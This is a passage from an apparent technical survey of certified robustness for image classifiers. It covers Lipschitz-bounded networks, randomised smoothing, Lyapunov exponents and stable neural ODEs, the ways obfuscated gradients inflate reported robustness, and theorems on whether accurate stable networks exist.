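Some kinds of layer cannot represent every function that the limit allows. According to Brau and colleagues, plain stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent the absolute value while keeping a slope of 1. Residual layers, which add a correction to their input as in the last formula, can approximate any function with $L=1$ and a single output. Nobody has settled whether the same holds for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers need.

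Preserving length also rules out familiar image operations such as blurring, which flattens a fine checkerboard almost to grey. Hu and colleagues show that a small filter acting on one channel preserves length only if it has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image and, if the entry is −1, reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses orthogonal matrices to mix channels. It contains no self-attention, which has no finite global Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

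The larger drop in clean accuracy comes from training for wide margins. A network with $L=1$ trained only to classify correctly gives valid certificates, but their radii are close to zero. To certify a radius $\epsilon$, designers therefore use losses that widen the margin until the correct class's score leads by about $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with different losses. Depending on the loss, it reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 (about 0.14). The architecture could therefore reach good clean accuracy, but not when trained to maximise certified accuracy.

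### Randomised smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 how to obtain a certificate from any classifier without changing its layers. Their method, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most common labels under this noise. Let $\Phi^{-1}$ be the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations: 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.9 becomes 1.28. The majority label cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

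$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, this gives 0.64.

This too is a Lipschitz guarantee. A small change to the image shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap almost completely and the vote cannot change abruptly, however erratic the original classifier is. More exactly, $\Phi^{-1}$ of each label's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance. The gap between two labels' $\Phi^{-1}$ values therefore shrinks by at most $2/\sigma$ per unit of distance, and dividing the gap by that rate gives $R$. For two classes with a flat boundary between them, $R$ is the exact distance to the boundary.

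Nobody can compute $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly for a large network, so the certificate relies on estimates from random samples and has a small chance of being wrong. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepts an error probability of 0.1%. With these settings, even if every copy gets the same label, the test shows only that $p_A$ is at least 0.9993, which limits the certified radius to about $3.2\sigma$. A larger $\sigma$ raises this limit but makes the copies harder to classify.

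One remedy is to remove the noise before classifying. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) did this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Hedayatnia and colleagues found that the cleaned images still differ from those the classifier has learned, and they trained the classifier on examples where this difference is especially misleading. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces the computation needed for sampling by calculating the effect of the noise through a locally linear approximation of the network, which makes certification nearly ten times faster.

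The guarantee is much weaker for ℓ∞ budgets. Changing each of $d$ inputs by $\epsilon$ gives a perturbation of ℓ2 norm $\epsilon\sqrt d$, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ covers an ℓ∞ budget of only $R/\sqrt d$. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes such conversions as a route to state-of-the-art ℓ∞ certificates. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers 2.3/255, well short of the usual 8/255. For an ImageNet network with 150,528 inputs, a radius of 1 covers 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest possible change in an 8-bit pixel value. Increasing $\sigma$ in proportion to $\sqrt d$ would offset this loss, but the noise would then hide the image unless the additional pixels repeated their neighbours. Lipschitz networks designed for the ℓ2 norm lose the same factor of $\sqrt d$ in the conversion.

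### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The table gives leading results for both approaches, with all radii in the ℓ2 norm. The smoothing rows come from Hedayatnia and colleagues. The training data for BRONet and the CIFAR-10 version of LipNeXt included images from a generative model. LipNeXt has two ImageNet rows because Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Data set and method | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy (radius) |
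|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% (0.14), 68.6% (0.28), 55.8% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10, BRONet | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% (0.14), 67.4% (0.28), 54.5% (0.42) |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing with denoiser | about 50 million | 75.2% | 69.6% (0.25), 62.8% (0.5), 46.6% (1.0) |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% (0.14) |
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | 2 billion | 41.0% | 22.4% (1.0) |
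| ImageNet, BRONet | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% (0.14), 30.3% (0.28), 21.6% (0.42) |
| ImageNet, smoothing with denoiser | 639 million | 79% | 74% (0.5), 64% (1.0), 56% (1.5) |

An older smoothing result is still stronger at small radii on CIFAR-10. *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that picks the class for which a diffusion model best reconstructs the image. With smoothing, this classifier had 91.2% clean accuracy and 82.2%, 70.7% and 54.5% certified accuracy at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The best version needed on the order of a billion network evaluations per image, whereas LipNeXt needs one.

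Because smoothing takes so much computation, its results often rest on few images. Chen and colleagues used 512, and the ImageNet smoothing figures above come from 100, so the 64% at radius 1 is uncertain by about nine points either way. That uncertainty is much smaller than smoothing's lead of more than 40 points over LipNeXt. But the comparison is also between classifiers, because smoothing can use a strong pretrained transformer, while LipNeXt has to learn under its sensitivity constraint.

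The closest comparison with adversarial training is on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where the top RobustBench model has 87.28% robust accuracy. The smoothed diffusion classifier certifies 70.7% at the same radius, nearly 17 points less. LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 0.42, so it would be at least 31 points lower than the RobustBench model at 0.5. The true gaps may be smaller, since measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on a model's actual robust accuracy.

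Brau and colleagues also cite 74% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, but Prach and Lampert note that the study behind this figure used the ℓ∞ norm. The figure is therefore not directly comparable to the certified ones, though the numbers are close. On ImageNet, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 6.1 to cover the RobustBench budget of 4/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The largest radius Hedayatnia and colleagues report is 3, at which they certify 29% of their images.

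### Loose bounds, capacity or data

A better bound could certify more images without any change to the network, but only among those the network already classifies correctly. On ImageNet, the LipNeXt model for radius 0.14 misclassifies 43% of unperturbed images and classifies another 16% correctly but without certification. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.42, the largest LipNeXt misclassifies only 7% but leaves another 37% correct and uncertified. For each of those uncertified images, either the bound is too loose or the decision boundary lies within the radius.

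Prach and Lampert's experiments suggest that the bound is not the main obstacle. They trained networks with $L=1$ on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs without varying the images. One reached almost perfect certified accuracy on its training images even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images at every radius. The same bound applied to both sets, so it is tight enough to certify large radii when the network has learned the images well.

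For other classifiers, the choice of bound makes a large difference. Chen and colleagues first derived a single Lipschitz constant for a diffusion classifier, which gave an average certified radius of 0.156 and could not certify any radius above 0.39. They then used smoothing, which gives a bound that depends on how decisive the vote is at each image, and certified a modified version of the classifier at a radius of 0.5 on most images.

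Lai and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to limited capacity. They use Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of functions can fit random labels, and show that a small $L$ keeps it low. If a low-complexity network has wide margins on all its training images, its test error must also be low. However, Prach and Lampert's network achieved wide margins on the whole CIFAR-10 training set and still did badly on test images, so limited capacity does not explain its poor test performance.

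Capacity seems to matter more on larger data sets. Hu and colleagues made LipNeXt four times wider and raised its certified accuracy on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0% at radius 1. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.42 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small data set. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) proves that even well-separated classes can require exponentially large ReLU networks.

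Prach and Lampert regard the amount of data as the main limit, and they give an example in which it is the only one. Each input has many coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and every combination of them has its own randomly chosen label. One further, tiny coordinate has a sign that always matches the label. An ordinary classifier can be right every time by reading that sign, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the label of each combination separately, and the number of combinations doubles with each added ±1 coordinate.

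CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy on what remained, using patterns too faint for a robust classifier to use. They then restored only the 16 strongest directions. Ordinary training gave 86% accuracy on these images, but robust training gave 35% robust accuracy. The restored directions were easy to fit on the training set but helped little in classifying new images.

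They also found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified accuracy at radius 0.14, while extra computation on the same images helped much less. The trend continued with generated images, but the gains were smaller for stronger networks. Adding four million generated images, eighty times the original training set, raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at radius 0.14 and by 12 points at 0.42. At five points per doubling, the gain would have been more than 30 points. Either more data helps less as accuracy rises, or generated images improve a network less than real photographs do.

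## Treating layers as time steps: Lyapunov stability

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can greatly overestimate a network's sensitivity. Another approach is to treat each layer as a time step and follow a small change in the input through the whole network. Mathematicians have long studied physical systems this way, for instance by asking how far apart two pendulums end up after starting in almost the same position. They have several definitions of stability for systems that change over time, with different consequences for a classifier.

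### Equilibrium, stability and contraction

Suppose a point on a line moves at a speed that depends only on its position, $x'(t)=f(x(t))$. An equilibrium is a position where $f$ is zero, so a point that starts there stays there. An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if, for any distance one chooses, all points that start close enough to it stay within that distance forever. It is asymptotically stable if nearby points also converge to it. Contraction is a condition on pairs of points anywhere on the line: the distance between them shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-ct}$ for some fixed $c>0$. Four examples show the differences:

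- If $f(x)=0$, nothing moves. Every position is a Lyapunov stable equilibrium, but none is asymptotically stable, because a displacement of 0.01 remains 0.01.
- If $f(x)=-x$, every point follows $x(0)e^{-t}$. Zero is asymptotically stable, and the system is contracting.
- If $f(x)=x$, zero is an unstable equilibrium. A displacement of 0.01 grows to 1.48 by time 5.
- If $f(x)=x-x^3$, there are equilibria at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are asymptotically stable and the middle one is unstable. The system is not contracting, since points that start at −0.01 and 0.01 end up almost 2 apart.

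The last system classifies inputs by sending every negative input towards −1 and every positive input towards 1. It also shows why asymptotic stability is a weak guarantee of robustness. Both outer equilibria attract nearby points, yet an attacker can change the label of the input 0.01 by moving it just over 0.01 to the left. Asymptotic stability requires points in some neighbourhood of the equilibrium to converge to it, but does not specify the size of that neighbourhood.

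### Residual networks as Euler steps

Many image classifiers are residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input: $x_{k+1}=x_k+F_k(x_k)$. Euler's method for approximately solving a differential equation repeats a step of the same form, $x_{k+1}=x_k+h f(x_k)$, with a small time step $h$. A neural differential equation, or neural ODE, replaces the stack of layers with a differential equation. A small network supplies $f$, a numerical solver computes the state at a final time $T$, and a last layer converts that state into class scores.

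Euler steps can be unstable even when the equation they approximate is stable. For $f(x)=-x$, a step of size $h$ is $x\mapsto(1-h)x$. With $h=3$, each step doubles the distance between any two points, although the exact solution shrinks it. A network built from a stable equation therefore also needs a limit on $h$.

Ehrhardt and colleagues derive such a limit for the layer

$$x \mapsto x-h\,W^\top\sigma(Wx+b),$$

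where $\sigma$ is ReLU. A direct calculation covers any $\sigma$ that never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. Take two inputs $x$ and $y$, and let $u=x-y$ and $s=\sigma(Wx+b)-\sigma(Wy+b)$. Each entry of $s$ has the same sign as the corresponding entry of $Wu$ and is no larger, so $s\cdot Wu\ge\|s\|_2^2$. The squared distance after the step is then

$$\|u-hW^\top s\|_2^2=\|u\|_2^2-2h\,s\cdot Wu+h^2\|W^\top s\|_2^2\le\|u\|_2^2-h\,(2-h\|W\|^2)\,\|s\|_2^2 .$$

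The last term cannot increase the distance if $0\le h\le 2/\|W\|^2$. This result holds for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid function. If the slope of $\sigma$ can reach $\ell$, the upper limit on $h$ becomes $2/(\ell\|W\|^2)$. The proof fails for GELU, which is common in transformers, because GELU decreases for some inputs. The proof also requires the same matrix $W$ to appear on both sides of $\sigma$, which an ordinary residual layer does not require.

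When $\|W\|$ grows during training, Ehrhardt and colleagues divide the time interval into more steps. For example, with $\|W\|=4$ and a total time of 1, the step size limit is 0.125, so the block needs eight steps. They tested the design on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They attacked 1,000 images with 100 steps of projected gradient descent at ℓ2 budgets below 1. The non-expansive network and an ordinary residual network both had 88% to 89% clean accuracy, and the non-expansive one was more accurate under attack.

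### Finite-time Lyapunov exponents

A trained network usually stretches some small differences and shrinks others. Let $J_k(x)$ be the Jacobian of the state after $k$ layers, the matrix of its first derivatives with respect to the input $x$. Its largest singular value $\sigma_1$ is the factor by which the $k$ layers together stretch the most sensitive direction. The finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

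$$\lambda_k(x)=\frac1k\log\sigma_1\big(J_k(x)\big),$$

the average growth rate per layer. It is positive if the most sensitive direction grows and negative if all directions shrink. An exponent of 0.1 means a stretch of 7.4 over 20 layers but 22,000 over 100 layers, so comparing exponents between networks of different depths can mislead.

In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) trained fully connected networks to classify points in the plane as inside or outside a closed curve, then computed the exponent at the last hidden layer. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent was high along ridges that followed the decision boundary, and the direction of greatest stretching was perpendicular to these ridges. Such networks separate the classes by pulling apart neighbouring points on opposite sides of the boundary. Adding layers sharpened the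 ridges, but the total stretch levelled off once the network could separate the closest training points.

In wide networks the ridges disappeared. A wide network can spread its inputs over so many dimensions that the last layer can separate them even if the earlier layers don't stretch them much. Storm and colleagues confirmed that a network with random hidden weights and a trained output layer makes fewer errors as it gets wider, though it still makes more than a fully trained network. Two accurate classifiers can therefore have very different maps of Lyapunov exponents.

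They also trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons on MNIST digits. Images with higher exponents were more often misclassified, and an ensemble of similar networks gave less certain predictions for them. Along the path of an attack that turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent started low, rose near the boundary and fell again on the other side.

### When the boundary is not a ridge

In *Dynamics to decision*, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove that the ridge depends on where in the network one measures the exponent and on the training loss. Their simplest model has two equally common classes, each a Gaussian cloud with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Let $D$ be the distance between the clouds' centres, let $\alpha=D/\sigma^2$, and let $r$ be an input's signed distance from the plane halfway between the centres, which is the best possible decision boundary.

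The correct probability of the second class is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha r})$. A network that has learned it exactly has the slope

$$\frac{\alpha}{4}\,\mathrm{sech}^2\!\left(\frac{\alpha r}{2}\right)$$

at its probability output. The function $\mathrm{sech}^2$ equals 1 at zero and falls towards zero on both sides, so the exponent has its maximum exactly on the boundary.

The result for the score, one step earlier, depends on the loss. If training minimises the squared error between the score and a target of −1 or 1, the best score is $\tanh(\alpha r/2)$, which is again steepest at the boundary. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the best score is $\alpha r$. Its slope is $\alpha$ everywhere, so the exponent is constant and does not indicate where the boundary lies. The table shows the slopes for $\alpha=2$.

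| Where the slope is measured | On the boundary | At distance 1 | At distance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Score, trained with squared error | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Score, trained with cross-entropy | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All three rows describe classifiers with the same boundary, so a given input has the same margin under each. The theorems assume that training finds the best possible function. In a check of the probability result, a small network trained on 20,000 samples had a peak slope of 0.507, close to the theoretical value of 0.5.

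With three or more classes, the boundary can even be a minimum of the exponent at the probability output. Panahi and colleagues place three Gaussian clouds at the corners of an equilateral triangle. On the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability $a$, which ranges from 1/3 at the centre of the triangle to almost 1/2 far outside it. The boundary is a ridge where $a$ exceeds about 0.379 and a valley where $a$ is smaller. Sensitivity has a local minimum at the centre, where all three classes are equally likely, so along a path that crosses the boundary near the centre, it is lowest at the crossing. A trained network reproduced both cases, with a valley at $a=0.35$ and a ridge at $a=0.40$. In both, the most sensitive direction still pointed straight across the boundary.

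Hidden layers add another complication because the last layer may ignore part of what they compute. Panahi and colleagues give the example of a hidden state with two entries, $\tanh(x_1)$ and $\tanh(2(x_1-1))$, where the score uses only the first. The hidden state's slope rises from 1.01 at the boundary, $x_1=0$, to 2.04 at $x_1=1$, even though the slope of the entry that affects the score falls to 0.42. Storm and colleagues measured at a hidden layer, so their ridges are evidence about the networks they trained and do not follow from a general law.

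### Exponents as a measure of vulnerability

The exponent at an image therefore does not establish whether the image is easy to attack. It is the logarithm of a local slope, divided by depth, and it leaves out the score margin that an attacker has to overcome. In the cross-entropy model above, an input on the boundary and one ten units away have the same exponent at the score.

Dividing the score by its slope gives a first-order estimate of the margin. For the cross-entropy score with $\alpha=2$, this estimate equals the true distance. For the squared-error score, which flattens away from the boundary, it overestimates the distance, giving 1.8 when the true distance is 1 and 13.6 when it is 2.

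Panahi and colleagues fine-tuned a small network to concentrate its hidden sensitivity near the decision boundary. The task was "two moons", separating two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. After fine-tuning, the median first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary rose from about 0.95 to 2.18, with accuracy still at about 97%. However, the fine-tuning loss also penalised changes to the original scores, to keep the boundary where it was. If the boundary did stay in place, every input's true distance from it was unchanged, and the larger estimate reflects flatter scores. The experiment included no attack that could settle whether the true distances had grown.

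### Neural differential equations with stable equilibria

A designer can build stability into the network instead of measuring sensitivity after training. If a clean image's features lie near an asymptotically stable equilibrium, the differential equation should pull slightly altered features back towards that equilibrium. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kang, Ding and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea in a classifier called SODEF. An ordinary image network extracts features $z(0)$, a differential equation $z'=f(z)$ moves them until time $T$, and a fixed last layer compares $z(T)$ with one vector per class, where the class vectors point as far away from one another as possible.

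Training adds three penalties to the usual loss. One keeps $f(z(0))$ small, so that the features start near an equilibrium. The other two push the diagonal entries of the Jacobian of $f$ to be negative and larger in absolute value than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in their row. The eigenvalues of a matrix with these properties all have negative real parts, which makes an equilibrium asymptotically stable.

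Kang and colleagues prove that this cannot hold at every point of a continuous region of features. If every point were an equilibrium, $f$ would be zero throughout the region, as in the first one-dimensional example, and a displaced point would not move back. They therefore use penalties that enforce the conditions only approximately and on average, with finitely many stable equilibria.

The attraction also acts only on the features. If a tiny change to the image moves the features into another class's region, the equation pulls them towards the wrong equilibrium. Luo, Zou and Huang (2025), in *Learning Aligned Stability in Neural ODEs Reconciling Accuracy with Robustness*, prove a guaranteed radius for a related design, under ideal training, that makes this dependence explicit:

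$$\varepsilon^*=\frac{1-V_y(z(0))}{L_\phi L_V}.$$

Here $V_y$ is a learned function that equals 0 at the correct class's equilibrium and rises to 1 at the edge of its region of attraction, $L_V$ is its Lipschitz constant, and $L_\phi$ is the feature extractor's Lipschitz constant. With $L_V=1$ and $L_\phi=100$, the radius is at most 0.01, however strong the attraction is. The sensitivity of the layers before the dynamics must therefore still be limited.

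### Robustness or obfuscated gradients

In the reported CIFAR-100 results, AutoAttack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 reduced the accuracy of the network without a differential equation from 88% to zero, while SODEF's accuracy under the same attack was 79.10%. The result depends heavily on the final time $T$. The table breaks the result down by AutoAttack's four attacks. The two APGD attacks are versions of projected gradient descent, FAB uses gradients to search for the nearest boundary point, and Square uses only the network's outputs.

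| $T$ | Clean | APGD (cross-entropy) | APGD (score difference) | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.00% | 17.20% | 21.02% | 86.33% | 84.67% | 2.00% |
| 5 | 88.15% | 21.05% | 22.00% | 86.36% | 87.05% | 4.87% |
| 7 | 87.92% | 69.67% | 63.30% | 87.67% | 86.90% | 30.66% |
| 8 | 88.00% | 85.33% | 86.90% | 86.55% | 86.33% | 78.80% |
| 10 | 88.10% | 86.88% | 86.54% | 85.93% | 86.75% | 79.10% |

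Kang and colleagues attribute the rise to the equation having more time to remove the perturbation. But a defence can also raise measured accuracy through obfuscated gradients, depriving the attacker of useful gradients without removing the adversarial examples. Strong attraction can obfuscate gradients in this way. In the system $x'=x-x^3$, the derivative of the state at time 10 with respect to a starting point of 0.5 is about $2\times10^{-8}$. The final state is practically the same for all nearby inputs, so the gradient carries almost no information about the boundary half a unit away.

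The table fits this explanation at least as well. FAB and Square hardly worked even at $T=1$, when the network was clearly not robust, so their failure at $T=10$ is little evidence of robustness. Almost all of the improvement is against the two APGD attacks, which depend on gradients through the equation. The figures are also not fully consistent. At $T=10$, the accuracy drops from the four attacks run separately add up to 6.3 points, but the ensemble lowers accuracy by 9.0 points, which is impossible if all the runs used the same images and settings.

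Evidence from CIFAR-10 is more direct. Projected gradient descent applied to SODEF itself reduced its accuracy to 55.59%, but images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-18 reduced it to 34%. An attacker with full access to SODEF could have used those images too, so the direct attack missed many adversarial examples. Kang and colleagues name obfuscated gradients as a possible reason. Huang, Yu and colleagues raised the same suspicion about stabilised networks in their 2022 paper, *Adversarial robustness of stabilized neural ODE might be from obfuscated gradients*.

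Adding SODEF to a network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, gave a smaller and more credible improvement. AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.69% to 57.76% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and from 59.42% to 67.75% at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In the ℓ∞ tests, all three gradient-based attacks lowered accuracy more than Square, which uses no gradients, when the network used TRADES alone. With SODEF added, Square lowered accuracy more than all three, leaving 62.21%, compared with 82.92% for FAB. This reversal is a warning sign because access to gradients should not make an attack weaker.

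Luo and colleagues developed Zubov-Net to address the limits of earlier designs. It learns a separate region of attraction for each class and classifies inputs with the functions that define these regions. They attacked it with full access to all its parts, running each iterative attack for ten steps. Some of their CIFAR-10 results appear below, with an undefended ResNet-18 for comparison. Jitter is another iterative gradient attack.

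| Attack and ℓ∞ budget | ResNet-18 | Zubov-Net |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient-sign step, 8/255 | 39.66% | 56.83% |
| Projected gradient descent, 8/255 | 52.48% | 59.94% |
| Projected gradient descent, 16/255 | 51.97% | 59.37% |
| Jitter, 16/255 | 6.90% | 37.78% |
| AutoAttack, 16/255 | not reported | 6.84% |

These settings are too weak to measure robustness. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network normally has close to 0% accuracy under a strong attack at 8/255, yet the undefended ResNet-18 kept 52%. Ten steps lowered accuracy less than one step did, and doubling the budget changed almost nothing. Under AutoAttack at twice the usual budget, Zubov-Net kept 6.84%, compared with 3.31% and 4.32% for two earlier stabilised designs and up to 25.13% for adversarially trained networks. Combining Zubov-Net with TRADES gave 25.81%, less than a point above the best adversarially trained network. At this budget,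 stability without adversarial training therefore added little robustness.

### Finite depth

Lyapunov's definitions describe behavior over unlimited time, whereas a network has a fixed number of layers. Any network with a finite Lipschitz constant produces close outputs for inputs that are close enough, so an analogue of Lyapunov stability holds almost automatically. Assessing robustness requires knowing how close the inputs must be, which the definition does not specify.

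A system can also be asymptotically stable and still amplify differences for a while. In the system $x'=-x+10y$, $y'=-y$, both eigenvalues are −1, but a small initial difference in $y$ grows 3.7-fold by time 1 before shrinking to 0.5% of its original size by time 10. A network that stopped at time 1 would be sensitive, despite its stable equilibrium. A requirement on eigenvalues alone would allow this example. SODEF's conditions on the Jacobian exclude it, because the off-diagonal entry, 10, is larger in magnitude than the diagonal entry, −1.

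Stopping early can also separate inputs that have the same long-term future. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer (2026) point out that one input may lie on the path that another follows. The two are then at different points on that path at time $T$ and can receive different labels. Kuehn and Wöhrer therefore use finite-time exponents instead of the behaviour at infinite time. This answers the objection about depth, but the exponents still do not measure the distance to the boundary.

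### Contracting inputs and separating classes

A classifier has to keep different classes apart, but contraction brings all inputs together. Ehrhardt and colleagues show that a contracting system has exactly one equilibrium, to which every starting point converges. After enough time, images of a cat and a truck would have almost the same state. Luo and colleagues argue that designs with a single global equilibrium shrink the gaps between classes by attracting all inputs to one point.

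At finite depth the conflict is less severe, but the benefit is also smaller. Over time $T$, the system $x'=-x$ multiplies the difference between any two inputs by $e^{-T}$, whether that difference is an adversarial perturbation or the gap between two classes. A final layer can undo this rescaling, so uniform contraction neither prevents classification nor makes it more robust.

Kuehn and Wöhrer observed this compensation in networks trained on the two-moons dataset with a penalty on large exponents added to the loss. When the penalty covered the whole interval up to $T=10$, the exponents fell but the predictions hardly changed, because the last layer adjusted to the smaller differences. When it covered only the early part of the interval, the zone of low confidence around the boundary widened and accuracy stayed about the same. They did not report accuracy under attack. A wider low-confidence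 zone could help detect suspicious inputs, but it does not by itself move the boundary further from the data.

The arrangement in $x'=x-x^3$ is more useful, with points contracting within each class and separating at the boundary. Some expansion at the boundary is unavoidable, and robustness then depends on how far this zone of expansion lies from the data. Zubov-Net's training includes a term that pushes the regions of different classes apart, and removing it lowered the average accuracy over ten types of noise and attack from 67.05% to 65.72%. When Luo and colleagues also allowed stronger attraction within the regions, that average fell further, to 64.33%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.74% to 89.81%.

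## Whether accurate and stable networks exist and can be trained

Limiting a network's sensitivity, whether layer by layer or through its dynamics, has so far either reduced accuracy or left the network vulnerable to small perturbations. This may be because accurate and stable networks do not exist for images, because they need far more parameters than current networks have, or because training fails to find them. There are theorems about each possibility, and they rest on very different assumptions about the data.

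### Distances between the classes

If two images with different labels lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and no classifier can label both correctly. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether this happens in four data sets. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from every image to the nearest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distances. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet covers a subset of ImageNet's classes.

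| Data set | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Smallest distance between training images | Twice the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.01 |

All the distances exceed twice the budget, except for those involving a few training images, such as an SVHN picture that occurs twice with different labels. Removing three of SVHN's 73,257 training images eliminates the exceptions in that dataset.

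If images of different classes are always at least $2r$ apart, some classifier labels every image correctly under any perturbation smaller than $r$. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest image of each class and chooses the closest class. An image has distance 0 to its own class and at least $2r$ to every other. Moving it by less than $r$ changes each distance by less than $r$, so its own class remains the closest. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

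This argument depends on the distances between all possible images of the classes, but the measurements cover only the images in the data sets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that close pairs must be rare because none appeared in the test sets. They also built networks that are both accurate and robust on some of the data sets, and they conclude that training methods are responsible for the loss of accuracy. The adversarially trained networks they examined did much better on training images than on test images, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed this gap.

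The separation condition is easy to meet, however. In the ℓ∞ norm, two CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 colour steps. The argument would also work for arbitrary labels, provided that differently labelled images were far enough apart. It therefore shows that a robust classifier exists for these images, but not that anyone could learn one that is accurate on new images. Prach and Lampert offer human vision as better evidence that such classifiers exist, because people recognise new images accurately and small perturbations rarely mislead them. Their example with randomly labelled combinations shows that a robust classifier can exist even when learning it would require an unrealistic amount of data.

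### A theorem about fixed architectures

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove that for some classification problems the size of the network is the obstacle. They consider functions that give every point of the cube $[0,1]^d$ one of two labels, with $d\ge2$. For infinitely many of these functions, and for every $\epsilon>0$, they construct infinitely many probability distributions of inputs with the following property. Choose any architecture with hidden layers of widths $N_1,\dots,N_{L-1}$, any failure probability $p$ and any whole number $q\ge1$. Draw $n$ training and test points in total, where

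$$n \ge C\max\Big\{p^{-3},\; q^{3/2}\big[(N_1+1)\cdots(N_{L-1}+1)\big]^{3/2}\Big\}$$

and $C$ is an unspecified constant. With probability above $1-p$, three things are then true at once:

- Some network of this architecture minimises the training loss and labels every training and test point correctly.
- Every network of this architecture is unstable or wrong near at least $q$ of the points. A single perturbation smaller than $\epsilon$, which changes at most two coordinates, makes its output wrong by at least 1/2 at all of them.
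- A network of a different size labels all the points correctly and remains correct within a small radius around each.

The proof uses data whose labels alternate along the first coordinate, in stripes that become thinner towards zero. The second coordinate equals a tiny $\delta$ for points with one label and zero for points with the other, so a small network can label every point from this coordinate alone. Once an attacker erases that difference, only the stripes distinguish the labels. A network of fixed size can change its output label only a limited number of times along a line, so with enough data there are more stripes than it can fit. A larger network can fit the stripes and ignore the second coordinate.

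Bastounis and colleagues conclude that no training method with a fixed architecture, including adversarial training, can eliminate instability, and that more data may make it worse. For the functions they study, this is correct if the architecture stays the same while the data grow without limit. But their theorem requires a much larger $n$ than is usual in practice. With $C=q=1$, it applies to a network with two hidden layers of width 100 only above about a million data points, and to one with three layers of width 1,000 only above about $3\times10^{13}$. By comparison, CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. A designer who knows the size of the data set can also choose a network large enough that the theorem does not apply.

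The instability that the theorem guarantees is also much rarer than the instability of real networks. For the network with two layers of width 100 and a billion points, the condition allows $q=98$, so the theorem guarantees instability at only 98 points in a billion, and this share shrinks as $n$ grows. Ordinary image networks misclassify inputs close to almost every image. The stable alternative is guaranteed to be stable only within a radius of at most $(Cn)^{-4}$. For a million training points and $C=1$ this is $10^{-24}$, while one step of an 8-bit colour value is 0.004. The theorem refutes the claim that enough data and the right loss always produce a stable network of a given size, but it does not explain why networks trained on photographs are unstable.

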